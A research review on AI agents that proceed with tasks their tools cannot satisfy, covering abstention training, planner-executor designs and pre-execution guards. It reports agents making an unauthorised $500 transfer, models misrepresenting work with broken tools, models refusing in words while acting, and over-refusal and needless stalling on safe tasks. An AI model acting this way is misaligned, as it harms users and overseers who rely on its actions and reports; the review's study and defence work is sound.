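Before training, Qwen3-4B recognised the gap in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions but answered 42.7% of those anyway. After ten updates, that share fell to 4.5%. The model's ability to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions hardly changed. Linear probes fitted to the original model's hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.957 on that model and 0.955 on the trained one. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the training question, the improvement disappeared, so the model was learning from the gap and not from the format. Training also raised needless abstentions from 0% to 3.2% of answerable questions.

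The method works only if the model already responds to an instruction to abstain. Yin and colleagues' reasoning-trained model barely responded to a similar instruction, so the method would probably work poorly on it. Li and Gu tested only Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the smallest improved much less than the others.

Agents, too, seem to notice problems and proceed anyway. Liu and colleagues describe runs in which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then made an unauthorised $500 transfer. More reasoning before the transfer wouldn't necessarily have helped, because both models had already identified the problem.

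### What the training rewarded

The usual reward for reasoning gives a model no reason to act on what it notices. Yin and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward *r* with the group's average:

advantage = *r* − average reward in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose that a success gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, and that in a group of eight attempts, two succeed, five fail, and in one the agent says it can't do the task. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives each success an advantage of 0.75 and gives the admission −0.25, the same as a wrong guess. If every training task has a solution, an admission never gets a positive advantage.

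Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that the Reasoning Trap arises because training on GSM8K teaches a model always to produce an answer, a habit it carries over to requests it should decline. AbstentionBench offers some support for this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, and found that it abstained less often after the final training stage, which was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

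Gu and colleagues provide a more direct test, because their plain reinforcement learning also used GRPO on reasoning models but changed the tasks and the reward. Some of the questions lacked a premise, and abstaining on those earned 1. Abstaining on an answerable question cost 1, a correct answer earned 1, and any other answer earned 0. Let *u* be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and *q* the model's chance of getting it right if it is answerable. Abstaining then earns 2*u* − 1 on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*q*, so abstaining is better when

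*u* > (1 + *q*) / (2 + *q*)

When *q* is 0.9, the model should abstain once it is about 66% sure that the question is unanswerable. Abstention roughly tripled in both models under this reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, by contrast, reinforcement learning had reduced abstention.

The best evidence involving tools comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It describes giving gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible, such as coding without necessary network access or research with disabled tools, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI then measured how often the model misrepresented what it had done. With broken browsing tools the rate was 11%, compared with 61% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. On coding tasks it was 17%, compared with 47% for o3.

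Both models reason before they answer, so reasoning alone can't account for o3's higher rates. But gpt-5-thinking differed from o3 in many ways, and its training tasks closely resembled these tests. On AbstentionBench, which is less like those training tasks, it abstained on 53% of the unanswerable questions, only modestly more than o3's 44%.

Rewarding refusal carelessly can be worse than not rewarding it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of the time. Refusing always earned that reward, so it was worth more than any attempt with less than a 5% chance of success, and an untrained agent probably makes many such attempts. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the agent's tools can satisfy the request. Developers can create requests that the tools can't satisfy by removing the necessary tools from some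 training tasks, as Cheng and colleagues did to build their test.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, both SynTool runs used the same reward, but hallucination when no tools were available rose by 7 points in the run without reasoning and by 55 in the run with it. The reward alone therefore doesn't explain the larger rise. Reasoning seems to amplify whatever the training rewards, and SynTool rewarded only finished tasks. To test this, researchers could repeat the run with reasoning, but remove the tools from some tasks and reward the model for saying they are missing. Yin and colleagues list new reward designs among the remedies they didn't explore.

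## Whether a separate planning step catches missing tools

An agent that reasons before a call may still not compare what a refund involves with what its tools can do. A developer can make that comparison harder to skip by giving it to a separate model. In a planner-executor design, one model divides the task into steps and a second model carries them out. If the planner lists "reverse the card payment" as a step, it then has to name a tool for that step, and neither `get_order` nor `transfer_funds` can do it.

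The best evidence for a separate planning step comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose single agents went ahead with 23.5% to 73.9% of unsatisfiable tasks. With a planner, the rate fell to between 2.6% and 19.6%. But they never measured how often the planners stopped tasks the tools could satisfy, so the planners may have been better at recognising unsatisfiable tasks or may just have stopped more tasks overall.

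### How planner and executor divide the work

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the planner's output as a graph of subtasks whose arrows show which must finish before others start. Planning before acting slows down simple tasks, and the result depends heavily on the plan. In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for planner-executor designs, the planner affected task success more than the executor did. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the score stayed at about 30% even when a stronger model carried out the steps.

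The executor may also lack the information to correct a bad plan. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), executors never see the user's original request, which keeps their subtasks simple. If the planner turned the broken lamp into "send 60 euros to this account", the executor would have a clear instruction and a tool that fits it, but no information that the customer had asked for a refund.

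A planner's instructions can make it more likely to go ahead with a request. The planner prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) requires a plan in which "the executor needs ZERO judgment calls". Under the same prompt, the planner must schedule a search before concluding that information is missing, a rule intended to stop the executor from falling back on asking the user.

Matching steps to tools is a separate skill from planning. *Planning, Creation, Usage* (2024) tests it by giving a model a correct plan and a tool set that may be incomplete, then asking whether each step that needs a tool has a suitable one. A deployed planner also has to write the plan itself, and a vague step such as "return the money" can hide a missing tool.

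### How FeasiGen makes tasks unsatisfiable

Cheng and colleagues' pipeline, FeasiGen, starts from tasks with a closed tool set, a fixed list that the agent can't extend. It removes the tools that agents built on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all used in their successful runs. If *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the sets of tools that the three agents used, the removed set is

*C* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *S*₃

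Suppose the shop has six tools, `get_order`, `find_customer`, `read_policy`, `issue_refund`, `transfer_funds` and `send_email`, and three agents successfully refund the lamp:

- *S*₁ = {`get_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_email`}
- *S*₂ = {`find_customer`, `get_order`, `issue_refund`}
- *S*₃ = {`read_policy`, `get_order`, `issue_refund`}

Here *C* = {`get_order`, `issue_refund`}, and the test agent receives the other four tools. With only the first agent's run, the pipeline would also have removed `send_email`, which a refund doesn't need. But a tool that all the agents used may not be essential, since they may all have looked up the order out of habit. Removing `get_order` also makes it easier to notice that a tool is missing, because the test agent can't find the order. Of the 283 tasks that annotators checked, 96 had lost more than one tool. FeasiGen may therefore be easier than the original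 lamp case, where the agent can look up the order and lacks a tool only for the last step.

Of the 1,036 resulting tasks, 445 come from BFCL, 300 from StableToolBench, 184 from API-Bank and 107 from τ-bench. Annotators confirmed 94.7% of the tasks they checked (95% interval 91.4% to 96.8%). In eight of the 15 tasks they rejected, a remaining tool could do much the same job as the one removed, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary. In two others, the user's message already contained the value that the missing tool would have looked up.

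Cheng and colleagues say they kept only tasks that all the models had completed, including 107 from τ-bench. That is hard to reconcile with their evaluation, in which GPT-5.5 completed only 32 (19.4%) of the 165 original τ-bench tasks. The construction runs may have used a different prompt or several attempts, but Cheng and colleagues don't explain the difference. The tasks themselves are probably sound, since the annotators confirmed 28 of the 30 τ-bench tasks they checked.

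### Single agents with an instruction to stop

Every model received an instruction to assess the task before acting and, if a required tool was missing, to reply only with "STOP" and what was missing. The instruction also forbade workarounds with unrelated tools. An agent without this instruction might attempt tasks with missing tools more often than these models did.

| Model | Satisfiable tasks completed | False continue rate | False continue rate on τ-bench | Tokens when it stops | Tokens when it carries on |
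|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 35.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 25.2% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 67.3% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 93.5% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 99.1% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 86.0% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
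| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% | 91.6% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 97.2% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

The overall rates give each benchmark equal weight, so τ-bench's 107 tasks count as much as BFCL's 445. If every task counted equally, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate would be 44.4% instead of 55.4%.

The two models that stopped most reliably also completed the fewest satisfiable tasks, perhaps because they wrongly declined some of them.

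In this study, any final reply that doesn't announce a stop counts as "continuing", even if the agent never called a tool. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 of the runs counted this way and found that in 91 the agent had answered directly, without using any required tool. They describe these runs as correct completions and suspect that the models had memorised benchmark answers. But for every model, the number of supposedly correct completions equals the number of tasks it failed to stop (223 for GPT-5.5, for example), and they count the same runs as failures in their token figures. It is therefore safer to treat these runs as failures to stop. If the agent called no tools at all in many of them, a check before tool calls would have had nothing to block. The description leaves this unclear, because an agent that called only unsuitable tools would also have used none of the required ones.

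Reasoning mode lowered the false continue rate from 75.7% to 61.1% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 72.4% to 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B. Yin and colleagues, in contrast, had found more hallucination with reasoning in every pair they tested. For Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning raised the rate from 40.0% to 44.7%, and nearly all of that increase came from StableToolBench, where the rate rose from 25.0% to 42.0%. On that benchmark, the model tended to list outside services the user could try when reasoning was on, and gave a short refusal when it was off.

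Larger models aren't consistently better at stopping. Cheng and colleagues describe the Qwen3.5 family as improving steadily with size, but the 27B model beat both the 35B and the 122B. Those two use only about 3 and 10 billion of their parameters for each token, so their total size doesn't reflect how much computation they do. In the Llama 3.1 family, the false continue rate rose by 29.3% from the 70B model to the 405B. When the models made no tool call, the 70B explicitly refused in 80% to 88% of runs and the 405B in 63% to 76%. The 405B more often offered partial answers or suggestions. Cheng and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two families to how each was trained, which is plausible but untested.

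### What changed with a planner

Cheng and colleagues tested eight pairs, always with two different models. The last column below is a calculation from their single-agent results. It gives the rate that each pair would have if both models could stop a task, each behaved as it did alone, and their mistakes were independent:

P(pair continues) = P(planner continues) · P(executor continues)

The calculation multiplies the two rates on each benchmark and averages the four products.

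| Planner | Executor | Planner's model alone | Pair | Two independent chances to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 2.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 54.6% | 7.3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-OSS-120B | 23.5% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-122B | 24.3% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 23.5% | 15.9% | 14.7% |
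| GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.5% | 17.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.5 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 5.6% |

The paper describes the improvement as an average fall from 54.6% to 17.5%, but each figure comes from a single system. The first is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone, and the second is for the same model with GPT-5.5 as its planner. The four models that served as planners averaged 40% alone and 11% as planners.

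The choice of planner affected the rate more than the choice of executor. With GPT-5.5 as executor, the rate ranged from 4.1% to 19.6% depending on the planner, while changing the executor under a fixed planner moved it by at most 4.9 points. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B stopped most reliably as single agents but were the two weakest planners, so a developer can't pick a planner from single-agent scores.

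Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning helps because the planner must list the capabilities a task needs before either model calls a tool. The Qwen and DeepSeek results fit this explanation. Their pairs did much better than two independent chances to stop would predict, so the planning role seems to have changed how these models behaved. The pairs with GPT planners did worse than that prediction, so a second chance to stop could account for their whole improvement. Judging by token counts, some of GPT-5.5's pairs seem to have stopped only after the executor had begun work.

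On API-Bank, planning often made results worse. GPT-OSS-120B alone went ahead with 15.2% of those tasks, but its pairs went ahead with 29.3% and 33.2%. Two of GPT-5.5's three pairs also did worse than GPT-5.5 alone.

The study can't fully separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the models, because the paired systems had a different prompt, two rounds of planning and a second model. A cleaner test would use the same model in both roles and compare that pair with a single agent that judges feasibility twice.

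### How often planners stop satisfiable tasks

Qwen3.5-122B stopped far more often on unsatisfiable tasks when it planned, but planning may also make it stop more often on satisfiable ones. Cheng and colleagues note in their appendix that they ran the pairs only on unsatisfiable tasks, so the planners' false rejection rate is unknown.

The appendix gives each pair a combined score over satisfiable and unsatisfiable tasks, but it takes the success rate on satisfiable tasks from the executor working alone. On τ-bench, Qwen3.5-122B planning for GPT-5.5 stopped all 107 unsatisfiable tasks, and the pair's combined score is 51.1%. A planner that stopped every task would also get 51.1%, although it would complete none of the 165 satisfiable tasks and its true score would be 39.3%.

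Even a small rise in wrongful stops could cancel the benefit. Let *u* be the share of requests that are unsatisfiable. A planner that lowers the false continue rate by Δ*FC* and raises the false rejection rate by Δ*FR* reduces the total number of mistakes only if

(1 − *u*) · Δ*FR* < *u* · Δ*FC*

Suppose the shop adds Qwen3.5-122B as a planner for GPT-5.5 and gets the same rates as in the study. The false continue rate falls by 19.4 points. If 5% of requests are unsatisfiable, total errors stay the same when the planner wrongly stops about one more in every hundred satisfiable requests. If 30% are unsatisfiable, that number rises to about eight in every hundred. The shop might accept more wrongful stops for payments, since a needless rejection usually costs less than a mistaken transfer.

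How many tokens a separate planning step uses is also only partly known. Pairs with Qwen3.5-122B as planner used about half as many tokens to stop as that model did alone, while pairs with GPT-5.5 as planner used up to twice as many as GPT-5.5 alone. Neither figure includes planning for satisfiable requests, which are likely to make up most of a shop's traffic.

### Other tests of planning first

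Writing a complete plan doesn't by itself make a model notice a missing tool. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to plan whole tasks before acting, and removed needed tools from 100 of the tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rejected 75% of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 16%, and Qwen3-VL-30B rejected 2%. All 12 models were able to reject tasks at the planning stage, as each rejected at least 60% of the tasks with contradictory requirements. Eight rejected contradictory tasks far more often than tasks with a missing tool, while GPT-5 and the three Gemini models rejected both kinds at similar rates.

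The same study offers some indirect evidence about wrongful stops. Sun, Wang and colleagues had three models carry out tasks from two other benchmarks, once directly and once after writing a plan. Five of the six results were better with a plan. The exception was Qwen3-VL-235B's score on ToolSandbox, which fell from 80.7% to 79.1%, although the same model's average reward on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, rose from 0.47 to 0.58. If planning had caused many wrongful stops, these scores should have dropped. However, the published results don't include a count of such stops, and these planners may have been encouraged less to stop than Cheng and colleagues' planners were.

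*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 tasks whose solvability a program can establish exactly. Ten have no solution, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck is gone. Systems that had to submit a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable recognised 22 of 240 such cases (9.2%), while agents that acted one step at a time recognised 10 of 120 (8.3%). Sketching subgoals first didn't help either. It led to one correct detection in 40 attempts, compared with two when systems were simply asked for a plan.

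The planners called a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts, but they missed too many unsolvable tasks to be useful. The result may not carry over to current models, because the study deliberately used older ones that don't reason at length, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The unsolvable tasks also failed because of problems such as a missing object, too little capacity or an impossible goal, not because an action had been removed from the list.

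### Proving that no plan exists

A developer can replace the planning model with a classical planner, a search program that works on a formal description of the available actions. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) builds that description automatically from the tool list. Each tool becomes an action that requires certain inputs and produces certain outputs. A language model reads the request and names one tool for each result the user wants. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that makes all the necessary inputs available.

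Suppose a user asks for the weather in Nice, and the forecast tool needs coordinates. If no tool can look up a city's coordinates, the search runs out of states to explore and returns "NOPLAN". This proves that no sequence of calls the system allows can complete the request. If the search instead reaches its limit of 2,048 states, it returns "LIMIT", and a working sequence may still exist.

The proof covers cases where a supporting tool is missing, but the refund request lacks the final tool, the one that would issue the refund. The language model has to output either the name of a tool that can issue a refund or a record that no tool can. If it outputs `transfer_funds`, the search finds a valid plan for sending the money. A second language model checks whether the result matches the request, but only after the call has run.

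A proof can also lead an agent to reject a request that its tools could satisfy. The planner connects tools by the names of their inputs and outputs, so if one tool returns `lat` and another requires `latitude`, it treats them as unrelated unless the developer has declared them equivalent. Shrestha and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the tool list as their software translates it. They report that 11% of turns ended in NOPLAN or LIMIT, but not how many ended in a proof or how many proofs were right about the real tools.

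They compared formal search with a planning model on task success, not on rejection. When they replaced the search with a language model, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points for two open models, but by at most 4.8 points for GPT-5 mini. Formal search therefore helps less when the planning model is stronger.

### Open tool sets

FeasiGen works only with closed tool sets, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. If the shop's agent can search a large catalogue of tools or write its own code, it may find another way to issue the refund, so removing `issue_refund` doesn't make the request unsatisfiable. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* requires a discovery step, which makes more sense in this setting.

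A developer can partly restore a closed set of tools by running the tool search first, freezing its results, and then having the planner match each step to a tool on that list. If the agent then stops wrongly, the search could have missed a tool or the planner could have rejected a suitable one. To tell these apart, the developer needs to log which tools were on the planner's list when it stopped.

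## Whether a check before each tool call works the same with every model

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a planner judged each request before the first call, and its success depended heavily on which model did the planning. A pre-execution check instead inspects each proposed call, and a developer can keep the same check when the backbone model changes. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) make the fullest argument for such checks in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*. With their checks in place, seven models blocked nearly the same share of hazardous actions, between 87.5% and 90.8%. But the checks look for missing inputs, unconfirmed results and missing approval, and a request that the tools can't satisfy may have none of these faults.

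### Compliance bias

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use "compliance bias" to mean an agent's tendency to proceed even when it lacks the inputs, evidence or authorisation to act safely. They argue that training, benchmarks and product metrics all reward proceeding. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) had earlier used the same term for agents that yield to misleading claims.

Training on human feedback favours the answers that people rate highly. Raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, and earlier research found that this teaches models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian infer that an agent with this habit will also act to please users, even when the action is irreversible. They also cite Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that training models to reason made them less likely to abstain from answering. Both findings concern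 written answers, so it is plausible but untested that they apply to actions too.

The paper examines how three well-known benchmarks award points. AgentBench compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that looked it up. WebArena limits the number of steps, so an agent that spends steps on verification may run out. GAIA scores only the final answer. On product metrics, the paper argues, without data, that a company sees the effect of a needless question at once, while the harm from an unauthorised payment appears later and staff may treat it as a one-off.

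The argument about benchmarks has the best support. It fits Liu and Han's finding that an instruction to act without asking raised GPT-5.4's official BFCL score. But Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian overstate it when they say that current benchmarks contain no scenarios where pausing is correct. BFCL's irrelevance items reward making no call, and in *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) report that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench require a refusal. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian themselves cite a finding that an agent that returns empty responses scores 38% on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o.

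### Three checks and three ways to recover

They call a justified pause "informed abstention". It should respond to a specific unmet condition, lead to a next step and leave a record. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and applies three checks:

1. The first check compares the call with the tool's list of required fields. If a manager writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the company employs two Sarahs, the check blocks the payment because the employee's ID and the reason are missing.
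2. The second check confirms the state of the system. For a bonus payment, it looks for a new entry in the ledger up to five times, half a second apart, and issues a warning if none appears.
3. The third check sends the whole conversation to a separate guard model, GPT-4o, which decides whether the user has explicitly approved the action.

After each pause, the agent should ask for the missing field by name, run a limited verification that gives it no new powers, or tell a human what it is about to do and let them decide. The software also writes a structured message for each pause, such as a constraint error that names the tool and the missing fields.

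The first check works only if the agent leaves the field empty. If the agent guesses which Sarah the manager meant, the field contains a valid ID, and only the third check can still stop the payment. The paper describes the second check as coming between the other two, but in the paper's worked example it runs after the call, so, like ToolGate's postconditions, it can report a problem but can't prevent it. The guard doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or system prompt, which makes it harder for manipulated text to mislead both models at once.

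### Seven models under three conditions

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote 24 scenarios about staff administration and server maintenance, and GPT-4o-mini wrote five variations of each, for a total of 144. The agent should pause in the 120 hazardous scenarios and act in the 24 safe controls. In a typical safe control, the agent offers to pay a bonus to a named employee and the user replies, "Yes, confirmed. Submit the bonus."

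Each model worked under three conditions. With no policy, its prompt told it to proceed efficiently and not to delay. With a prompt-only policy, the prompt asked it to avoid guessing unclear values and to make sure the user wanted any sensitive operation. In the third condition, the software applied the three checks. Two measures summarise the results:

safety rate = hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused or warned / all hazardous scenarios

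usability rate = safe tasks completed without needless friction / all safe tasks

| Model | Hazardous blocked, no policy | Prompt only | With checks | Safe completed, no policy | Prompt only | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 63.3% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
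| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% | 75.8% | 90.8% | 25.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 75.8% | 90.0% | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% | 77.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

Without a policy, the models blocked between 50.8% and 80.0% of hazardous actions and completed between 25.0% and 91.7% of safe tasks. With the checks, blocking varied by only about three percentage points across models, but completion still ranged from 75.0% to 91.7%. Llama completed fewer safe tasks with the checks than without any policy, while the other six models completed more.

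Compliance bias, a tendency to proceed, also can't explain all of the results. With no policy, the two Claude models left at least seven in ten safe tasks undone, even though they were prompted not to delay. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this the opposite form of compliance bias, but it seems more accurate to say that models differ in how they balance acting and pausing.

### Why the prompt-only policy had opposite effects

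Under the prompt-only policy, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 safe tasks, down from 19. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian explain that GPT-4o and the Claude models let the new instruction override the user's earlier approval and asked for confirmation again. GPT-5.4-mini and the Gemini models seem to have accepted the earlier approval, and they completed two to four more tasks than before. A developer who relies on a prompt therefore has to measure its effect on each model.

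Whether the checks fixed the problem is less clear. In the condition with checks, the prompt had an extra line telling the model to go ahead without asking again if the user had already approved the action, although the workshop version's appendix describes the prompts for the two conditions as identical. GPT-4o had failed by repeatedly asking for confirmation, and a check can't correct that because it runs only when the model proposes a call. The extra line is therefore probably responsible for much of GPT-4o's rise from one completed task to 22. A run with the line but without the checks would show how much the line contributed, but the paper doesn't report one.

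The researchers also scored the conditions differently. With the checks, the scoring program first looked for the software's error messages and the record of tool calls. Without the checks, GPT-4o judged only the agent's final reply, which may not match what the agent did. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that, under prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 still performed a forbidden action in 79.3% of the cases where it refused in words. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found that a model's refusals in chat were a poor guide to its tool calls. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's figures for the first two conditions may therefore overstate how many hazardous actions the models avoided.

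### How much the convergence shows

The test is too small to rank the models by usability. Each of the 24 safe controls counts for 4.2 percentage points, so the gap between 75.0% and 91.7% is four tasks. If every original scenario produced six versions, the 24 controls are variations on four situations. Even if all 24 were independent, the 95% interval around 18 successes would run from about 55% to 88%.

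The blocking rates are based on more scenarios, but the safety rate counts a warning from the second check as a block, even when the action has already run. The models also failed in different ways despite their similar totals. With the checks, GPT-4o still failed 6 of the 24 scenarios about unconfirmed results, while Llama failed 1.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the ceiling of about 91% to agents that refuse without calling a tool, which leaves the checks nothing to inspect. That doesn't fully explain the ceiling, because a refusal in a hazardous scenario should count as a success. Some of the remaining failures may come from the scoring or the guard.

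A third measure, the informed refusal rate, is the share of pauses that name the unmet condition. It is 100% with the checks because the software can't block a call without naming a condition. No judge assessed whether the named condition was the right one. Without a policy, Llama named a condition in only 49.2% of its pauses, so a guaranteed explanation could be a real improvement for it. The Claude models already named one in about 95% of theirs.

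The guard is also a language model, so the third check can fail in the same way as the backbone model. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), three models serving as outside guards let through 10.5% to 16.6% of attempts to break a policy. Claude Sonnet 5, which received the policy and policed itself, let through 13.2% to 14.8%. The comparison is rough because the guards judged a fixed set of calls while Sonnet 5 produced its own, but it gives little reason to assume a second model will do better. A guard trained for the task let through about 8%.

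### Other tests of the same check on different models

Kang and colleagues compared two kinds of guard on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the backbone model's prompt already includes the company's policy. ToolGuard, which is unrelated to ToolGate, uses coded rules that check only the proposed call. PolicyGuard uses a language model that reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right in all four attempts.

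| Backbone model | Policy in prompt only | With coded rules | With a guard that reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The coded rules were the same for all three models, but they helped one and hurt two. They blocked many legitimate calls, and the models recovered from these blocks to different degrees. On the 26 tasks that required an action, Sonnet's consistent successes fell from 13 to 5. The guard that read the conversation helped all three models, but Kang and colleagues always ran it on the same model as the agent, so the mechanism wasn't quite the same each time.

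They also prove that a guard that sees only the call must sometimes err. Let *A* be the call, *H* the conversation before it, and *p* the probability, given both, that the call complies with the policy. The smallest average squared error such a guard can achieve is

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)]

The first term is the error that remains when the guard reads the conversation, and the second is the error added by not reading it. Suppose the lamp shop's agent sends 60 euros to customers, half the time as a raffle prize and half the time as a mistaken refund. The two calls can be identical, so only the conversation distinguishes them. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.25, which is the error of a guard that always outputs "50%".

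Having the agent review its own calls helped less than using a separate guard. When GPT-5.4 checked its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it got 50% of the tasks consistently right, compared with 58% when a separate instance of GPT-5.4 checked them. The difference is four tasks, so it is modest evidence for separating the two roles.

Coded rules can also help models of very different strength. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used four coded rules on the same airline tasks, where the tools run any well-formed call even if the policy forbids it. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 61.2% to 71.6% for GPT-5.2, although the second gain is uncertain (95% interval 0.4 to 20.8 points). In an audit, one rule was right every time it fired, and another only 5% of the time. *TACT-Bench* (2026) reverses Kang and colleagues' ranking. With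 Claude Opus 4.8, coded rules made no false blocks, while PolicyGuard with its checklist made them in 8.2% of benign cases. But the coded rules blocked only 3 of 232 calls in total. The quality of the rules seems to matter at least as much as whether code or a model applies them.

A check can stop the same call from every model, but the model still has to decide what to do next. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that their software allows only calls that satisfy the written policy. With five Qwen models, no forbidden call ran, but the change in task success ranged from −6.5 to +4.4 percentage points, even though each denial came with a reason and a hint. When the denial gave no reason, four of the five models did worse. Enforcement can also reduce task completion by more than this. *If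 Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) compared enforcement with prompt rules on four models, mainly for access to data. With enforcement, failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but fulfilled requests also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

### A refund that passes every check

Each of Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's three gaps closes when someone supplies a value, a confirmation or an approval. None of the three is the lack of a suitable tool, and nothing the customer with the broken lamp says can give the agent a refund tool.

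Suppose the agent writes, "I can refund the 60 euros to your account ending in 4417. Shall I go ahead?" The customer agrees, and the agent proposes a call to `transfer_funds`:

1. The call contains an amount and a recipient, so no required field is missing.
2. The guard reads the conversation and finds that the customer approved this amount and this account.
3. The transfer runs, the shop's balance falls by 60 euros, and the state check confirms it.

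The log now shows a complete, approved and verified payment, but the order still hasn't been refunded. The agent used the wrong tool with correct values, as in other calls that fit a tool's inputs but not its purpose.

The customer's approval also doesn't count as the shop's. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that the person with authority may not be the one in the conversation. If the shop required an employee to approve each transfer, the employee might catch the mistake by noticing that the order would stay open. The employee knows what a refund involves, which none of the three checks covers.

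A developer could add a fourth check that gives the guard the tool's description and asks whether the call would achieve what the user requested. The experiment can't show how well this would work, because its results don't distinguish an agent that correctly recognised a missing tool from one that asked a question. Its scoring instructions put a reply that an operation is "outside the agent's capabilities" in the same category as a request for a missing employee ID.

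### Writing a policy for every tool

All of these checks require someone to describe the tools. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's design, the developer records each tool's required fields, whether it needs approval and which part of the system's state to verify. They say a small team can do this in one sprint if the tool set is limited. They concede that it becomes a governance problem with hundreds of varied tools, because engineers may lack the knowledge and authority to decide who can approve what. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for 43 tools, and people had to review and correct a model's drafts.

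Automatically drafted rules also need careful checking. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn written policies into rules, then checked the rules with ordinary code. Ten of the 79 candidate rules for an airline survived, as did 5 of the 53 for a retailer. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded.

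Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian respond to the concern about needless blocks by arguing that developers can tune the balance between safety and usability. That is reasonable in principle, but they tested only one version of their guard, so they haven't shown how much a stricter one would reduce usability. They also acknowledge that their rules favour explicit approval, which may not suit organisations where people give approval informally or afterwards. They accept, too, that two workplace domains are too few to generalise from.

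## What inconsistent rejection means for safe deployment

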